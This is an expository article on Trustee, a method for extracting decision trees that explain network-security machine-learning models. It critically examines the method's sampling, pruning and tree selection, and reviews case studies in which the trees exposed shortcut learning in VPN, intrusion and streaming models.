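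1. Trustee draws M rows from D at random, all with the same probability. If M is 30% of the data, this gives 30,000 flows.
2. It splits the sample into a training part and a test part. A talk by Jacobs and colleagues gives the proportions as 70% and 30%, so there are 21,000 flows for training and 9,000 for testing.
3. CART fits a tree to the training part.
4. The tree predicts a label for each flow in the test part. Suppose that 450 of the 9,000 predictions differ from the teacher's. The share of matching labels is then 0.95.
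5. Trustee queries the teacher for the correct labels of these 450 flows and adds the pairs to D, which grows to 100,450 rows.

After N rounds, Trustee keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and discards the others.

Fitting many trees to different samples of D, and testing each on rows it was not fitted to, is more complicated than fitting one tree to all of D but gives a fairer comparison. A tree without a size limit keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, so it matches the teacher perfectly on its own training data whatever the teacher does. Jacobs and colleagues regard such a tree as largely an artefact of the method that produced it.

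Trustee compares the trees by fidelity instead of accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues tested this choice in an ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time. The choice made no significant difference for the three models they tried, whose outputs hardly differed from the true labels. The researchers expect it to matter more for less accurate models.

Picking the best of many trees also makes the chosen tree look better than it is. Suppose N is 50, every tree would match the teacher on 95% of fresh inputs, and the test part has 600 rows. By chance alone, the measured fidelities then have a standard deviation of about 0.009, and the highest of the 50 is about 0.97 on average. With 100,000 test rows or more, the effect is negligible.

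### What adding the errors back does

Step 5 comes from DAgger, but it has a different effect here. DAgger adds states that the tree reached while in control, most of which the teacher had not labelled before. In Trustee, the 450 flows were already in D with the teacher's labels, so querying the teacher again returns the same labels. The step therefore has an effect only if D is a list that can contain the same row several times. A flow with three entries is then sampled three times as often as a flow with one, so the step gives more weight to flows that earlier trees got wrong.

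In his doctoral thesis, *Enabling Self-Driving Networks with Machine Learning*, Jacobs (2022) claims that in reinforcement learning the step also helps to correct a surrogate's course when it gets into an unknown state. The algorithm as printed cannot do this by itself, since it never adds a state that was not in the original data.

The copies also inflate the measured fidelity. When a flow has several entries in D, one may end up in the training part of a sample and another in the test part. A tree grown until its leaves are pure reproduces every row of its training part, so it gets the test copy right even if it has learned nothing general. If each sample is 30% of D and 70% of the sample is used for training, a given copy has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance of being in the training part. For a test flow with nine other copies in D, the chance that at least one of them is in the training part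 is 1 − 0.79⁹, or 88%.

There is an opposite effect too, because the copies are of difficult flows and make the test part harder. Suppose that 5% of the original flows are difficult, and that a tree gets such a flow right only if a copy of it is in the training part. The tree gets all other flows right. Its fidelity on fresh flows is then always 0.95, but the measured value changes with the number of entries that each difficult flow has in D:

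| Entries per difficult flow | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 0.959 |
| 20 | 0.994 |

The measured fidelity first falls and then rises, even though the trees are equally good in every round. In this example, Trustee would pick a tree from the first or last rounds for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Real data are less extreme, because a tree that learns one difficult flow usually also gets some similar flows right.

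This is an inference from the published pseudocode, and the released program may behave differently. The Trustee package's documentation lists a switch for the step, which is on by default and intended only for ablation studies, but it does not specify how the program handles copies. A user can avoid the problem by setting some rows aside before the first round and measuring the final tree's fidelity on them.

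Jacobs and colleagues tested the step on three of their models. It was unnecessary for two of them, whose largest trees had only 7 and 47 nodes. For the third, a classifier of network attacks with trees of up to 1,491 nodes, it made the trees roughly 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2% to 3%. Copies in the test part could account for such a small gain in fidelity. The reduction in size is better evidence because it does not depend on a test part, but it comes from a single complicated model.

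The pseudocode needs some adjustment for teachers with numerical outputs, because it counts every prediction that differs from the teacher's as an error. A regression tree rarely matches a decimal number exactly, so nearly the whole test part would go back into D in every round, and the difficult rows would get no special weight. A tolerance for small differences would solve this.

### Top-k Pruning

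The tree that wins the inner loop can still have hundreds of nodes. Trustee shortens it with a method that Jacobs and colleagues call Top-k Pruning. It ranks the branches, meaning the paths from the root to a leaf, by the number of input rows that each one classifies, and keeps the k largest. Here is an invented tree with five branches and 1,000 flows:

| Branch | Label | Flows | Share covered so far |
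|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 520 | 52% |
| 2 | Port scan | 260 | 78% |
| 3 | Flooding | 130 | 91% |
| 4 | Harmless | 60 | 97% |
| 5 | Data theft | 30 | 100% |

With k = 3, the reader sees three rules that cover 91% of the flows. A fourth rule would add six percentage points and a fifth only three. In their talk, Jacobs and colleagues point out such diminishing returns in a plot of real results, but they follow from the ranking itself, since each branch is at most as large as the one before.

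Jacobs and colleagues argue that small branches often reflect details of the training data rather than the teacher's main decisions, and that reading the largest branches is often enough to find a fault. But in the example, anyone who reads only three branches learns nothing about how the teacher recognises data theft, and for a security model the rarest class may be the most important. Balancing the data beforehand, so that every class has the same number of rows, makes rare attacks more likely to appear in the tree.

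When there are many classes, balancing the data limits how much of it a few single-class branches can cover. Jacobs and colleagues balanced the data for a classifier that distinguishes 13 attacks and harmless traffic, so each such branch can hold at most a fourteenth of the rows, or about 7%. The pruned tree they print shows three branches that hold 7% each, and the remaining 79% of the rows follow branches that are not shown. Ten single-class branches could cover at most 71%. The tree can still expose a fault in one of the classes it covers, as they note, but it does not describe most of the teacher's decisions.

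In his thesis, Jacobs also claims a guarantee that the individual branches of the large tree accurately reflect the teacher's decisions, but high overall fidelity does not ensure this. If a tree matches the teacher on 99% of inputs, all the mismatches could fall in one branch. That branch could then disagree with the teacher on up to 2.5% of its inputs if it handles 40% of the total, up to 14% if it handles 7%, and all of them if it handles 1%. Keeping the largest branches therefore favours the more reliable ones.

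#### Comparison with other pruning methods

Jacobs and colleagues compared Top-k Pruning with three common methods on the same attack classifier: limiting the tree's depth while it grows, limiting the number of leaves, and cost-complexity pruning, which Metis uses. The depth limit did worst. The other three methods had similar fidelity for a given number of branches, but Top-k and cost-complexity pruning did slightly better than the leaf limit, mainly at fidelities of 0.9 and above.

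Top-k Pruning is therefore no more faithful than cost-complexity pruning. Its advantage is that k directly sets how many rules the expert has to read, whereas the effect of cost-complexity pruning's penalty α on the tree's size is hard to predict. The advantage is modest, because one can try values of α until the tree has the desired size.

The two methods can also keep different branches. Cost-complexity pruning keeps a split if it prevents enough errors, while Top-k Pruning selects branches only by how many rows they hold. Suppose a large group of harmless flows is spread over two branches with the same label. Top-k Pruning may keep both and drop a smaller branch with a different label. Cost-complexity pruning would merge the two harmless branches if they share a parent, because the split between them prevents no errors.

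Jacobs and colleagues maximise fidelity first and prune afterwards because they expect a tree that starts with higher fidelity to keep more of it. The two methods that prune a finished tree did slightly better, which supports this. But Trustee prunes only the most faithful tree from each inner loop, and that tree may not be the most faithful after pruning. Pruning all the candidates and comparing the results would add little time, since fitting the trees takes most of it.

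### Choosing the most typical tree

Each tree is trained on only a sample of the data, so an inner loop can end with an unusual tree. Trustee therefore repeats the inner loop S times, in an outer loop, to produce S pruned trees. It then measures the agreement between each pair, which is how often the two trees give the same output for the same input. Trustee returns the tree with the highest mean agreement with the others.

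Suppose that there are three trees, A, B and C, and that a separate batch of flows serves to compare each pair. A and B agree on 98% of their batch, A and C on 84%, and B and C on 80%. (On one shared batch, B and C would have to agree on at least 82%, since each differs so little from A.) The mean agreements are:

- for A, (0.98 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.91
- for B, (0.98 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.89
- for C, (0.84 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.82

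Trustee returns A. It does not use the three trees' fidelity to make this choice, so it would still return A even if C matched the teacher best.

Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the outer loop is necessary by switching it off. They ran Trustee 50 times on the attack classifier, with 50 rounds in the inner loop, samples of 593,123 rows and k = 10. Most of the trees had high fidelity and high mean agreement with the rest, but in a few runs the mean agreement was only about 80%. They name three of these runs as examples. If there were no others, a user who ran the inner loop once would have a 6% chance of getting such a tree. With ten runs, the outer loop would almost always have enough typical trees to choose from.

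The loop protects against unlucky samples, but agreement among the trees does not show that they are right. They all learn from the same teacher and the same data, and CART has the same biases each time. If two features are strongly correlated and the teacher uses one of them, every tree may split on the other, and the trees would then agree almost perfectly while misleading the reader about which feature the teacher uses.

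Trustee can also reject a better tree because it agrees less with the others. Suppose that eight of ten trees agree with each other on 98% of inputs, the other two also agree with each other on 98%, and trees from different groups agree on 80%. Each tree's mean agreement with the other nine is then 0.94 in the larger group and 0.82 in the smaller one. Trustee would return a tree from the larger group even if the two in the smaller group matched the teacher more closely.

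Agreement also depends on how much data the trees share. If M were 100% and the draw took every row once, all the trees would come from the same pool of rows. Agreement would then be high but would reveal little about how the trees depend on the data. The pseudocode also does not reset D between inner loops, so copies added in one loop remain in the next, which makes the S trees less independent than the word "repeat" suggests. This too is an inference from the pseudocode, not from the released program.

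Finally, agreement compares only the trees' outputs, and trees with different rules can still agree. The two iris trees in the first section, for example, agree perfectly on one species but split on different features, so they are different explanations. To check whether the explanation is stable, a user has to look at the splits of several trees.

Jacobs and colleagues write that the outer loop prevents obviously misleading explanations, but that proving an extracted tree is not misleading is still an open research problem.

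### Settings

As a starting point, Jacobs and colleagues suggest 10 outer rounds with 50 inner rounds each, samples of 30% of the data, and ten branches. This requires fitting 500 trees and pruning ten of them. The released Trustee package has different defaults for two of the four settings:

| Setting | Suggested in the paper | Default in the package |
|---|---|---|
| Outer rounds, S | 10 | 5 |
| Inner rounds, N | 50 | 50 |
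| Sample size, M | 30% of the data | 2,000 rows |
| Branches kept, k | 10 | 10 |

The sample size makes the biggest difference. The attack classifier's data had nearly two million rows, so the default would use about 0.1% of them for each tree, while the published experiments used 30%. A class that makes up one in 10,000 rows would be missing from about four in five of the default samples.

Too large a sample makes overfitting more likely, while one that is too small can miss part of the teacher's behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues also expect a small sample to require more outer rounds. They recommend trying several sample sizes and comparing fidelity on training and test data. The choice of k depends mainly on how many rules the expert is willing to read.

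If the user reruns the whole algorithm with a larger k, the new run will usually prune a different tree because the samples are random. The additional branches may then not belong to the tree that the expert has already studied. Jacobs and colleagues mention this and leave its consequences for future work. The Trustee package returns the large tree along with the pruned one, so a user can avoid this by keeping the large tree and reading more of its branches.

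Besides the winning tree, the package can return every tree from the outer loop whose mean agreement is at least 0.9, so an expert can compare the splits of several stable trees. Users can change this threshold.

Users also need to check which tree a reported fidelity belongs to. The example on the Trustee project page extracts a large tree and a pruned tree from a classifier of iris flowers, then prints a "global fidelity report". The program computes this report from the large tree's predictions on flowers set aside at the start, which is good practice because no copies of them can get into the training data. But a person will normally read the pruned tree, whose fidelity may be much lower. Measuring that fidelity requires running the same test on the pruned tree.

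## The trust report and what it found in security models

Trustee presents the pruned tree in a trust report, which an expert checks for signs that the model has learned the wrong thing. Jacobs and colleagues define trusting a model as being comfortable giving it control. High test scores alone cannot justify that trust, because training often does not determine which of several solutions a model learns. For example, a classifier may have learned what an attack looks like, or only which computer the attacks in the dataset came from. Both solutions do equally well on test data from the same source, but the second fails elsewhere. This problem is called *underspecification*.

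One confirmed fault of this kind is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but a model may still have such a fault when none is found, because the pruned tree may omit it or the expert may overlook it. According to Jacobs and colleagues, proving that an arbitrary model is free of underspecification remains an unsolved problem.

### How an expert uses the report

The report shows the tree as a diagram, with the feature and threshold at each split and the number of input rows on each branch. It also plots how the values of the most important features are distributed in the dataset.

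An expert looking for shortcuts starts with the number of features. If just a few can classify nearly all the rows, or all the rows of one class, the model may rely on an easy cue. The expert can usually tell quickly whether the cue makes sense. A tiny tree may also mean that the task is simple and does not need machine learning.

Spurious correlations are links between a feature and the label that exist only in the dataset. To look for them, the expert removes the most important feature, retrains the teacher, extracts a new tree and repeats the procedure. If accuracy hardly drops, the teacher is using substitute features, which Jacobs and colleagues take as a strong indication of spurious correlations. However, a real attack can leave several traces, and a sound model could lose one and rely on the others. The expert therefore has to check what the substitutes are.

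The plots help with out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. An expert can compare the plotted values with values in real networks. Protocols dictate many of these values, so artefacts of a simple test set-up often stand out.

The report only points out possible problems, which the expert has to confirm by testing the teacher itself, ideally on new data. Where new data are hard to get, Jacobs and colleagues suggest altering the existing data, for instance by rewriting packet headers, while keeping the inputs realistic. They also call for user studies with network operators. Without such studies, the evidence that the report is useful comes mainly from cases in which its own developers used it.

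Trustee's developers applied it to seven published models whose code and data were public, and found a definite or likely fault in every one. Their paper describes four of these cases in detail.

### VPN traffic: perfect fidelity and the wrong bytes

A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. In 2017, Wang and others published a neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic from other traffic, with reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Its input is the first 784 bytes of a recorded session, and each byte is a feature.

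Trustee's tree for this network has three splits and needed no pruning. It matched the network on every test case, for a fidelity of 1.00. The root tests whether byte 49 is at most 17, and the other two splits use bytes 43 and 47.

Jacobs and colleagues worked out what these bytes mean. The first 40 bytes of each file are metadata from the recording software, and the first packet follows. In the non-VPN files, the packet starts with an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending machines. About 90% of the VPN files lack this header and start directly with the IP header. Byte 49 is therefore the protocol number in most VPN files, either 6 or 17. In the non-VPN files, it is part of the sender's hardware address and happens to be above 17 for all but two machines. The other two splits handle the exceptions. The tree therefore classifies the files by how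 they were recorded rather than by any property of VPN traffic.

To test this finding, Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to mimic random non-VPN samples. By the tree's rules, the network should now have misclassified every VPN sample. Its scores did not change at all. They then altered whole ranges of bytes:

| Altered bytes | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1-score |
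|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

The second row contains the most important criticism of Trustee, which comes from its own developers. The tree agreed with the network on every test case, but the network did not need the three bytes that the tree used. As Rudin warned, two models can produce the same outputs without relying on the same inputs.

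For example, suppose a network takes a majority vote among five bytes, each of which reveals whether the file has an Ethernet header. In the original data the five bytes always agree, so a tree that uses only one of them matches the network every time. CART doesn't add the other four, because the first split already separates the classes. If somebody changes the byte that the tree uses, the tree switches its answer, but the network keeps the same answer by four votes to one.

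Jacobs and colleagues reply that nobody should expect three splits to capture the network's whole decision process. They use the tree as a starting point for investigation, and after the first test they looked for other shortcuts of the same kind. In a talk, they point to byte 23, which records the type of connection. Its value is 1 for files with Ethernet headers and 101 for files without them, so this byte alone is enough to show the difference that the tree found in byte 49.

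Altering the first 128 bytes finally made the network fail. The scores fit a network that labels almost every sample as non-VPN, a more specific explanation than Jacobs and colleagues' comparison to flipping a coin. If 55.5% of the test samples are non-VPN, and the few samples labeled VPN are all labeled correctly, then the scores, averaged with each class weighted by its size, are about 0.75 for precision, 0.555 for recall and 0.40 for F1. These almost exactly match the last row of the table. The network probably chose non-VPN because the altered headers were typical of non-VPN files.

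These figures also allow a rough estimate of how far fidelity can fall outside the original data. Once the three bytes have changed, the tree gets every VPN sample wrong, while the network still gets most of them right. If 44.5% of the samples are VPN, the tree's fidelity on the altered samples would be at most about 60%.

The tests with byte ranges show that the network depends on the first 128 bytes, which are mostly metadata and headers and make up 16% of the input. They do not show that the network learned nothing from the other 84%, because misleading headers could outweigh useful information elsewhere. But a classifier that fails when the headers change is of little use for finding VPN traffic. The tree therefore led to a real fault, although it identified the wrong bytes, and deleting those three bytes would not have fixed the network.

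### Heartbleed: 1,000 missed attacks

The second case is the attack classifier from the previous section, whose extracted tree had 899 nodes before pruning. The classifier is a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset that describes each flow by 78 features, such as its duration. Several research groups have reported precision and recall above 99% for models trained on this dataset.

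One of the attacks is Heartbleed. The attacker sends a server a short "heartbeat" message whose stated length is much greater than its actual length. A vulnerable server replies with a message of the stated length and fills the gap with data from its memory.

The test set, a quarter of the data, contained only three Heartbleed flows, compared with 680,000 flows from one flooding attack. Jacobs and colleagues therefore balanced the training data by duplicating rare examples. The root of the pruned tree identifies Heartbleed by a single feature, the size of the server's largest packet, with a threshold of about 12,000 bytes. The next two splits use port numbers to identify two password-guessing attacks, which looks like another shortcut.

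With the packet size removed from the data, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well. In the recordings, the attacker never closed the connection between heartbeats, so both features had extreme values. An attacker who closed the connection would produce much shorter times.

Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 such attacks with the tool that produced the originals, and the forest identified none of them. This is strong evidence of a fault, because closing a connection is a small and realistic change.

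It is less clear that the tree described the forest correctly. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the largest packets were about as big in the new attacks as in the old ones. If so, the tree's root rule would have caught the new attacks, and the forest must have depended on something else, probably the timing. This would be the same discrepancy as in the VPN case. But in the talk, they describe the amount of data from the server as similar to that in harmless traffic, which leaves some doubt.

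An analyst could have suspected this fault without a tree. Three flows in a quarter of the data suggest about a dozen overall, and copying those thousands of times adds no variety. The tree helped by indicating which features to examine, and that led to the idea of closing the connection.

### nPrintML: from 0.999 to 0.282

nPrintML, which Holland and others published in 2021, does without hand-made features. It turns each bit in the headers of a flow's first five packets into a feature with the value 0 or 1, or −1 if the bit is absent. This gives 896 features per packet and 4,480 in total. Software then chooses and trains a model automatically. On attacks from CIC-IDS-2017, the F1-score was 0.999.

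Trustee's tree also had a fidelity of 0.999. Its top splits use single bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass. The sender's operating system sets the starting TTL, and each router subtracts one. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the TTL at 64, and one flooding attack came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128.

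The binary values show why two bits can distinguish so much of the traffic. After one router, the two counters are at 63 and 127, or 00111111 and 01111111. Packets from inside that have not passed a router have values such as 64 or 128, or 01000000 and 10000000. The third bit from the left is 1 for the attacks and 0 for harmless traffic. The second bit separates the Windows attack from the others, though neither bit contains any information about what the packets do.

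Jacobs and colleagues then removed the TTL and other prominent features, retraining the model each time, until only the bits of the TCP options (optional settings in the packet header) were left. The F1-score was still 0.990, and the new trees still separated the classes with single bits. With thousands of features and little variety in the traffic, some bits will separate the classes by chance.

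To see how the original model would do elsewhere, they recorded about 12 hours of traffic on the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Suricata, a conventional intrusion detection system, supplied the labels. The test set had 4,047 flows in three classes of nearly equal size:

| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
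| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Average | | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.282 |

The average recall means that the model classified 31.5% of the flows correctly, less than the 33% it would have got right by always answering "harmless". Mislabelled flows can hardly explain a result this bad, although Suricata's alerts are an imperfect standard and "harmless" means only that a flow triggered no alert.

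Running the model on campus traffic would have exposed the failure without a tree. The tree was more useful for explaining why the model detected some port scans, in which an attacker tests which services a machine offers. One split checks whether a bit in the flow's second packet is absent. Most scans in the training data had only one packet, so the model could detect them by the absence of a second. On the campus network, most scanners sent a second packet to avoid triggering the target's defences, and the model missed them.

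### Kitsune: an attack that slows down

Kitsune, which Mirsky and others published in 2018, learns only from normal traffic. It consists of several autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce their input. Their error rises when the input is unlike the training data, and Kitsune uses this error as an anomaly score. The input has 115 features, which are 23 statistics each calculated over five time windows from 100 milliseconds to a minute.

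Jacobs and colleagues examined Kitsune on a two-hour recording of nine household devices, some of which became infected with the Mirai malware. Kitsune's highest score for harmless traffic was about 6.9, while its scores for attack traffic reached 14. The full tree's fidelity, measured by R-squared, was 0.99, and a version with only three branches had a fidelity of 0.94.

Both splits in the small tree use packet counts for a single sender, one over about a minute and the other over about 1.5 seconds. So Kitsune seemed to detect the attack by its volume. In the recording, infected devices flood their own network with address requests, at about six times the normal packet rate. Arp and others had already criticised this recording as unrealistic and shown that a simple statistical test detects the attack nearly as well as Kitsune.

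As a test, Jacobs and colleagues spread out the infected devices' requests to keep the rate below a limit. They made three versions with limits of 10 to 50, 30 to 70 and 50 to 90 packets per second. Kitsune's scores for the attack traffic fell as the volume fell, into the range of harmless traffic. Some harmless packets in the altered recordings also got unusually high scores. Jacobs and colleagues are not sure why, but suspect that the changed attack traffic affected the features of the harmless packets around it.

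This time the test confirmed the tree's main finding, that Kitsune depends on traffic volume. Slowing the attack changes every packet count in every time window at once, so Kitsune could not use a redundant count instead, which was the problem in the VPN case. But because all the counts change together, the test does not show that Kitsune depends on the two in the tree. Volume is a legitimate sign of a flood, and Kitsune's fault is that it misses a slower version of the attack. Jacobs and colleagues stress that it may still detect other attacks if its training data are realistic.

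### When Trustee and SHAP disagree

Another way to check a tree is to compare it with SHAP's feature importance values. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Using Explainable AI for Neural Network-Based Network Attack Detection* for a neural network that detects forged answers to requests for internet addresses. They took the largest of the tree's branches that lead to "harmless", which uses six features, and ran SHAP on 100 of the samples that follow it. The SHAP values confirmed that all six features push the network towards "harmless", but only one of them was among the ten most important features.

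Zou and colleagues conclude that the tree is consistent with the network's inner workings but does not fully reflect them. They suggest that the tree and SHAP measure importance differently. A tree uses features that separate the classes well across the whole dataset, while SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to particular predictions.

The two lists have only one feature in common, but they mostly contain different bits of the same fields. All ten of SHAP's features are bits of the TTL field in one of three packets, and so are four of the tree's six.

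Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, made a broader comparison with four intrusion detectors, including Kitsune. For a branch of the tree, they calculated what share of its features also appear among SHAP's most important ones, and averaged this overlap over three branches. These are the results for the Mirai recording:

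| Detector | Fidelity, full tree | Fidelity, ten branches | Overlap with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.167 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | 0.381 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 | not measured |

SHAP needed too much memory and time for HELAD. Kumar and Thing conclude that the two methods conflict for two of the other three detectors and agree for HorusEye. On CIC-IDS-2017, they found a conflict for all three.

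The exception is not valid, because a negative R-squared means that the tree predicts HorusEye's scores less accurately than always guessing their average would. A tree this inaccurate explains nothing about HorusEye, whether or not it shares features with SHAP. The figure of 0.167 for Kitsune is also doubtful, because the three branches had overlaps of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.37.

Even the corrected figure may overstate the conflict. SHAP's top three features for Kitsune are all packet counts, which fits both the small tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted and the results of their test with slower attacks. The overlap score counts only identical features as matches, so a packet count over ten seconds does not match one over a minute. If closely related features counted as one, the overlap would probably be higher.

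The study also shows how much Trustee's results can vary. On the same recording, Jacobs and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.99 for Kitsune, while Kumar and Thing reported 0.786. Two of the three main features in Kumar and Thing's tree are correlations between packet sizes, not packet counts. One possible reason for the differences is that Jacobs and colleagues used a balanced subset of 300,000 packets, while Kumar and Thing sampled from the original data, most of which is attack traffic.

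When Trustee and SHAP disagree, the detector itself has to be tested to find out which is right. When Kumar and Thing slowed down the attack, Kitsune's scores dropped sharply, HorusEye's dropped less, and HELAD's hardly changed. ENIDrift showed no clear pattern. The most prominent feature in HELAD's tree was a packet count, so a reader who ignored the tree's fidelity of zero would have expected HELAD to miss slower attacks too.

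### Collecting better data

In each of the four cases, the fault originated in the training data. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, therefore use explanations to decide which data to collect next. Some of them had also worked on Trustee. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Collect data and train a model.
2. Extract an explanation, preferably a global one such as Trustee's tree, and look for faults.
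3. Trace each fault to its cause in the data.
4. Change the data collection to remove the cause, then collect new data and start again.

They insist on new recordings from real networks. Adding random noise to existing examples works for images, but it can produce packets that violate the protocols or could never occur.

Collecting traffic repeatedly and in different places takes a lot of work, and the netUnicorn platform is meant to reduce it. A researcher describes small tasks, such as starting a web server or recording packets, and chooses machines by location. The platform then sets up the machines and runs the tasks. In one experiment on password guessing, the target server is in one company's cloud, and the attackers are 40 machines on the campus and 40 in each of two other clouds. The harmless users come from the same three places as the attackers, so a model trained on this traffic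 could not use TTL to separate the two groups as easily as nPrintML could.

Beltiukov and colleagues report that the loop improves how well models generalise, but they do not claim it guarantees success. It may take many rounds, as the VPN case shows. If the researchers had fixed only the three bytes in the tree, the network could have used byte 23 instead. Adding the missing Ethernet headers would have removed the cause of both shortcuts, so the third step matters more than the particular features in the tree.

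### A credibility crisis?

Several of the same researchers argue more broadly that networking research has a credibility crisis. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues published their editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, in a computer networking journal in January 2025, without peer review. They call a model credible if it also works in new settings and people understand how it decides and when it is likely to fail. They examined nine models from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023, all with reproducible results and almost perfect scores. They found none credible, and every fault came from how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used.

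Finding faults in all nine models is weak evidence of how common such faults are. Willinger and colleagues describe their search for papers as informal and ad hoc, and seven of the nine models come from the original Trustee study. Jacobs and colleagues warned in that study that their cases were in no way representative of the field.

The editorial also describes the trees more confidently than the VPN case justifies. Willinger and colleagues write that high fidelity means a tree mimics the model's decision-making process "for all practical purposes", and they suggest that experts could learn new strategies from such trees. An expert who tried this with the VPN tree would have learned a rule that the network did not need. A new strategy learned from a tree therefore needs the same kind of test as a suspected fault.

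"AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes" proposes that reviewers reject papers that only report a high test score. Authors should also explain why their model works and when it fails, and show that its score does not come from shortcuts, spurious correlations or memorised examples. The last demand cannot be met literally, because nobody can prove that a model has none of these faults. Reviewers could instead require authors to look for faults and to test the model on data from a different network. Testing nPrintML on campus traffic was enough to expose its faults without a surrogate.

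Willinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have used Trustee mainly on supervised learning problems and that decision trees cannot adequately copy some models. Only one of their nine models, Pensieve, was trained with reinforcement learning.

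## Trustee applied to a reinforcement learning policy

Pensieve is the only reinforcement learning policy among the seven models that Jacobs and colleagues examined with Trustee. Their paper covers it in one line of a table, which lists the data as recordings of Norwegian mobile connections, the tree's fidelity as 0.99, and the suspected fault as "potential out-of-distribution samples". They leave the analysis to a technical report. Jacobs summarises the case in his thesis with a short passage and a plot, but he does not show the tree, give its size or describe a test of the suspected fault. The evidence is much weaker than for the VPN or Heartbleed classifiers.

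### What Jacobs found

Jacobs extracted the tree mainly for comparison with earlier work, and his findings largely agree with it. He found that Pensieve relies heavily on the last bitrate and the buffer. The last bitrate was also at the top of Metis's tree, but this is weak evidence that Pensieve relies on it, because both trees could use it only because it predicts Pensieve's next choice well. Jacobs does not report varying this input to see whether Pensieve's choices change.

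He also found that Pensieve rarely picks 1,200 kbps or anything above 1,850 kbps. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, saw it pick 4,300 kbps regularly on a steady 3,000 kbps link. The rarity of high bitrates may be due to the Norwegian recordings rather than to Pensieve, because a slow mobile connection seldom justifies 4,300 kbps.

At similar sizes, Trustee's tree had a fidelity (F1-score) of 0.90 and Metis's tree had 0.60. The paper's table lists a higher fidelity for Trustee on Pensieve, 0.99, probably because that figure is for a different tree. In the same column, the figure for Kitsune is for the full tree rather than the pruned one, so the 0.99 may also be for a full tree.

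The 0.60 is harder to explain, since Meng and colleagues reported that their tree matched Pensieve in 84.3% of decisions. Part of the difference could come from how the F1-score is averaged. A tree with an F1-score of 0.9 for each of the four bitrates that Pensieve uses often, and 0 for the two it hardly uses, would have a plain average of (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 0.60, even though it matches Pensieve about nine times in ten. Jacobs does not specify how he averaged the scores for Pensieve. In his campus test of nPrintML he weighted each class by its size, which would make the two rare bitrates hardly matter here. The Metis tree in his comparison may also have been smaller than the published one, or he may have tested it on different connections.

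Jacobs then let both trees choose bitrates on links of constant capacity. Trustee's tree followed Pensieve much more closely than Metis's did, especially at 1,850 kbps and below. On the 1,850 kbps link, the overall rewards were 0.0095 for Pensieve, 0.0110 for Trustee's tree and −57.4 for Metis's tree.

The scale of these rewards is unclear. Under the simplest QoE score, always choosing 300 kbps would earn about 14 over a 48-chunk video, so Pensieve's 0.0095 would be a strangely low total. The numbers can't be per-chunk averages under that score either, because even a chunk at 4,300 kbps with an empty buffer would score only about −40 on this link. Jacobs may have used another version of the score, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret without knowing which.

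The Metis tree evidently did very badly on this link, which is surprising because the published Metis tree lost less than 0.6% of QoE on recorded connections. A tree that performs well on average can fail under particular conditions, and a perfectly steady link may be one of them. But one plot of about four minutes of streaming does not show that Metis's trees are generally worse. The Trustee project page lists code for the comparison, so other researchers could test more links and tree sizes.

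### What changes when the model is a policy

Trustee can start from a supervised classifier's training dataset, but Pensieve has no equivalent. The Norwegian recordings contain only the throughput of a connection over time. A state such as "nine seconds in the buffer, last chunk at 1,850 kbps" arises only when a controller streams a video over that connection. Someone therefore has to run Pensieve first and save the states it reaches.

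After that, Trustee needs no simulator and no Q-function, only the saved states and a function that returns Pensieve's choice for each. This makes it easier to apply than Metis, but it also removes the parts of Metis that deal with sequences of decisions:

| | Trustee | Metis |
|---|---|---|
| First states | A fixed dataset | Simulated sessions with the teacher in control |
| Later states | None | More states from the simulator, where the teacher takes over when the tree drifts away |
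| Extra weight | States that earlier trees got wrong | States where a mistake costs more return |
| Which tree to keep | The most faithful in each inner loop, then the one that agrees most with the others | One that stays close to the teacher's path |
| Pruning | Keeps the branches with the most states | Cuts the branches that prevent the fewest errors per leaf |

The second row matters most. If the teacher recorded the dataset, high fidelity shows that the tree matches the teacher in the states the teacher normally visits, but not that the tree can control the system. Suppose Pensieve changes the bitrate at 8 of the 48 decisions in a video. A tree that always repeats the last bitrate then has a fidelity of 40/48, or 0.83. If this tree controlled the player, it would keep its first bitrate for the whole video, however slow the connection became. It scores well on the recorded states only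 because Pensieve made the previous decision each time.

Metis would soon expose this problem, because the tree would drift from Pensieve's path in the simulator. In Trustee's algorithm, the tree's actions never determine the next state, so the compounding errors described earlier stay hidden. Jacobs's test on constant links is valuable for this reason, although it comes after the extraction and does not improve the tree.

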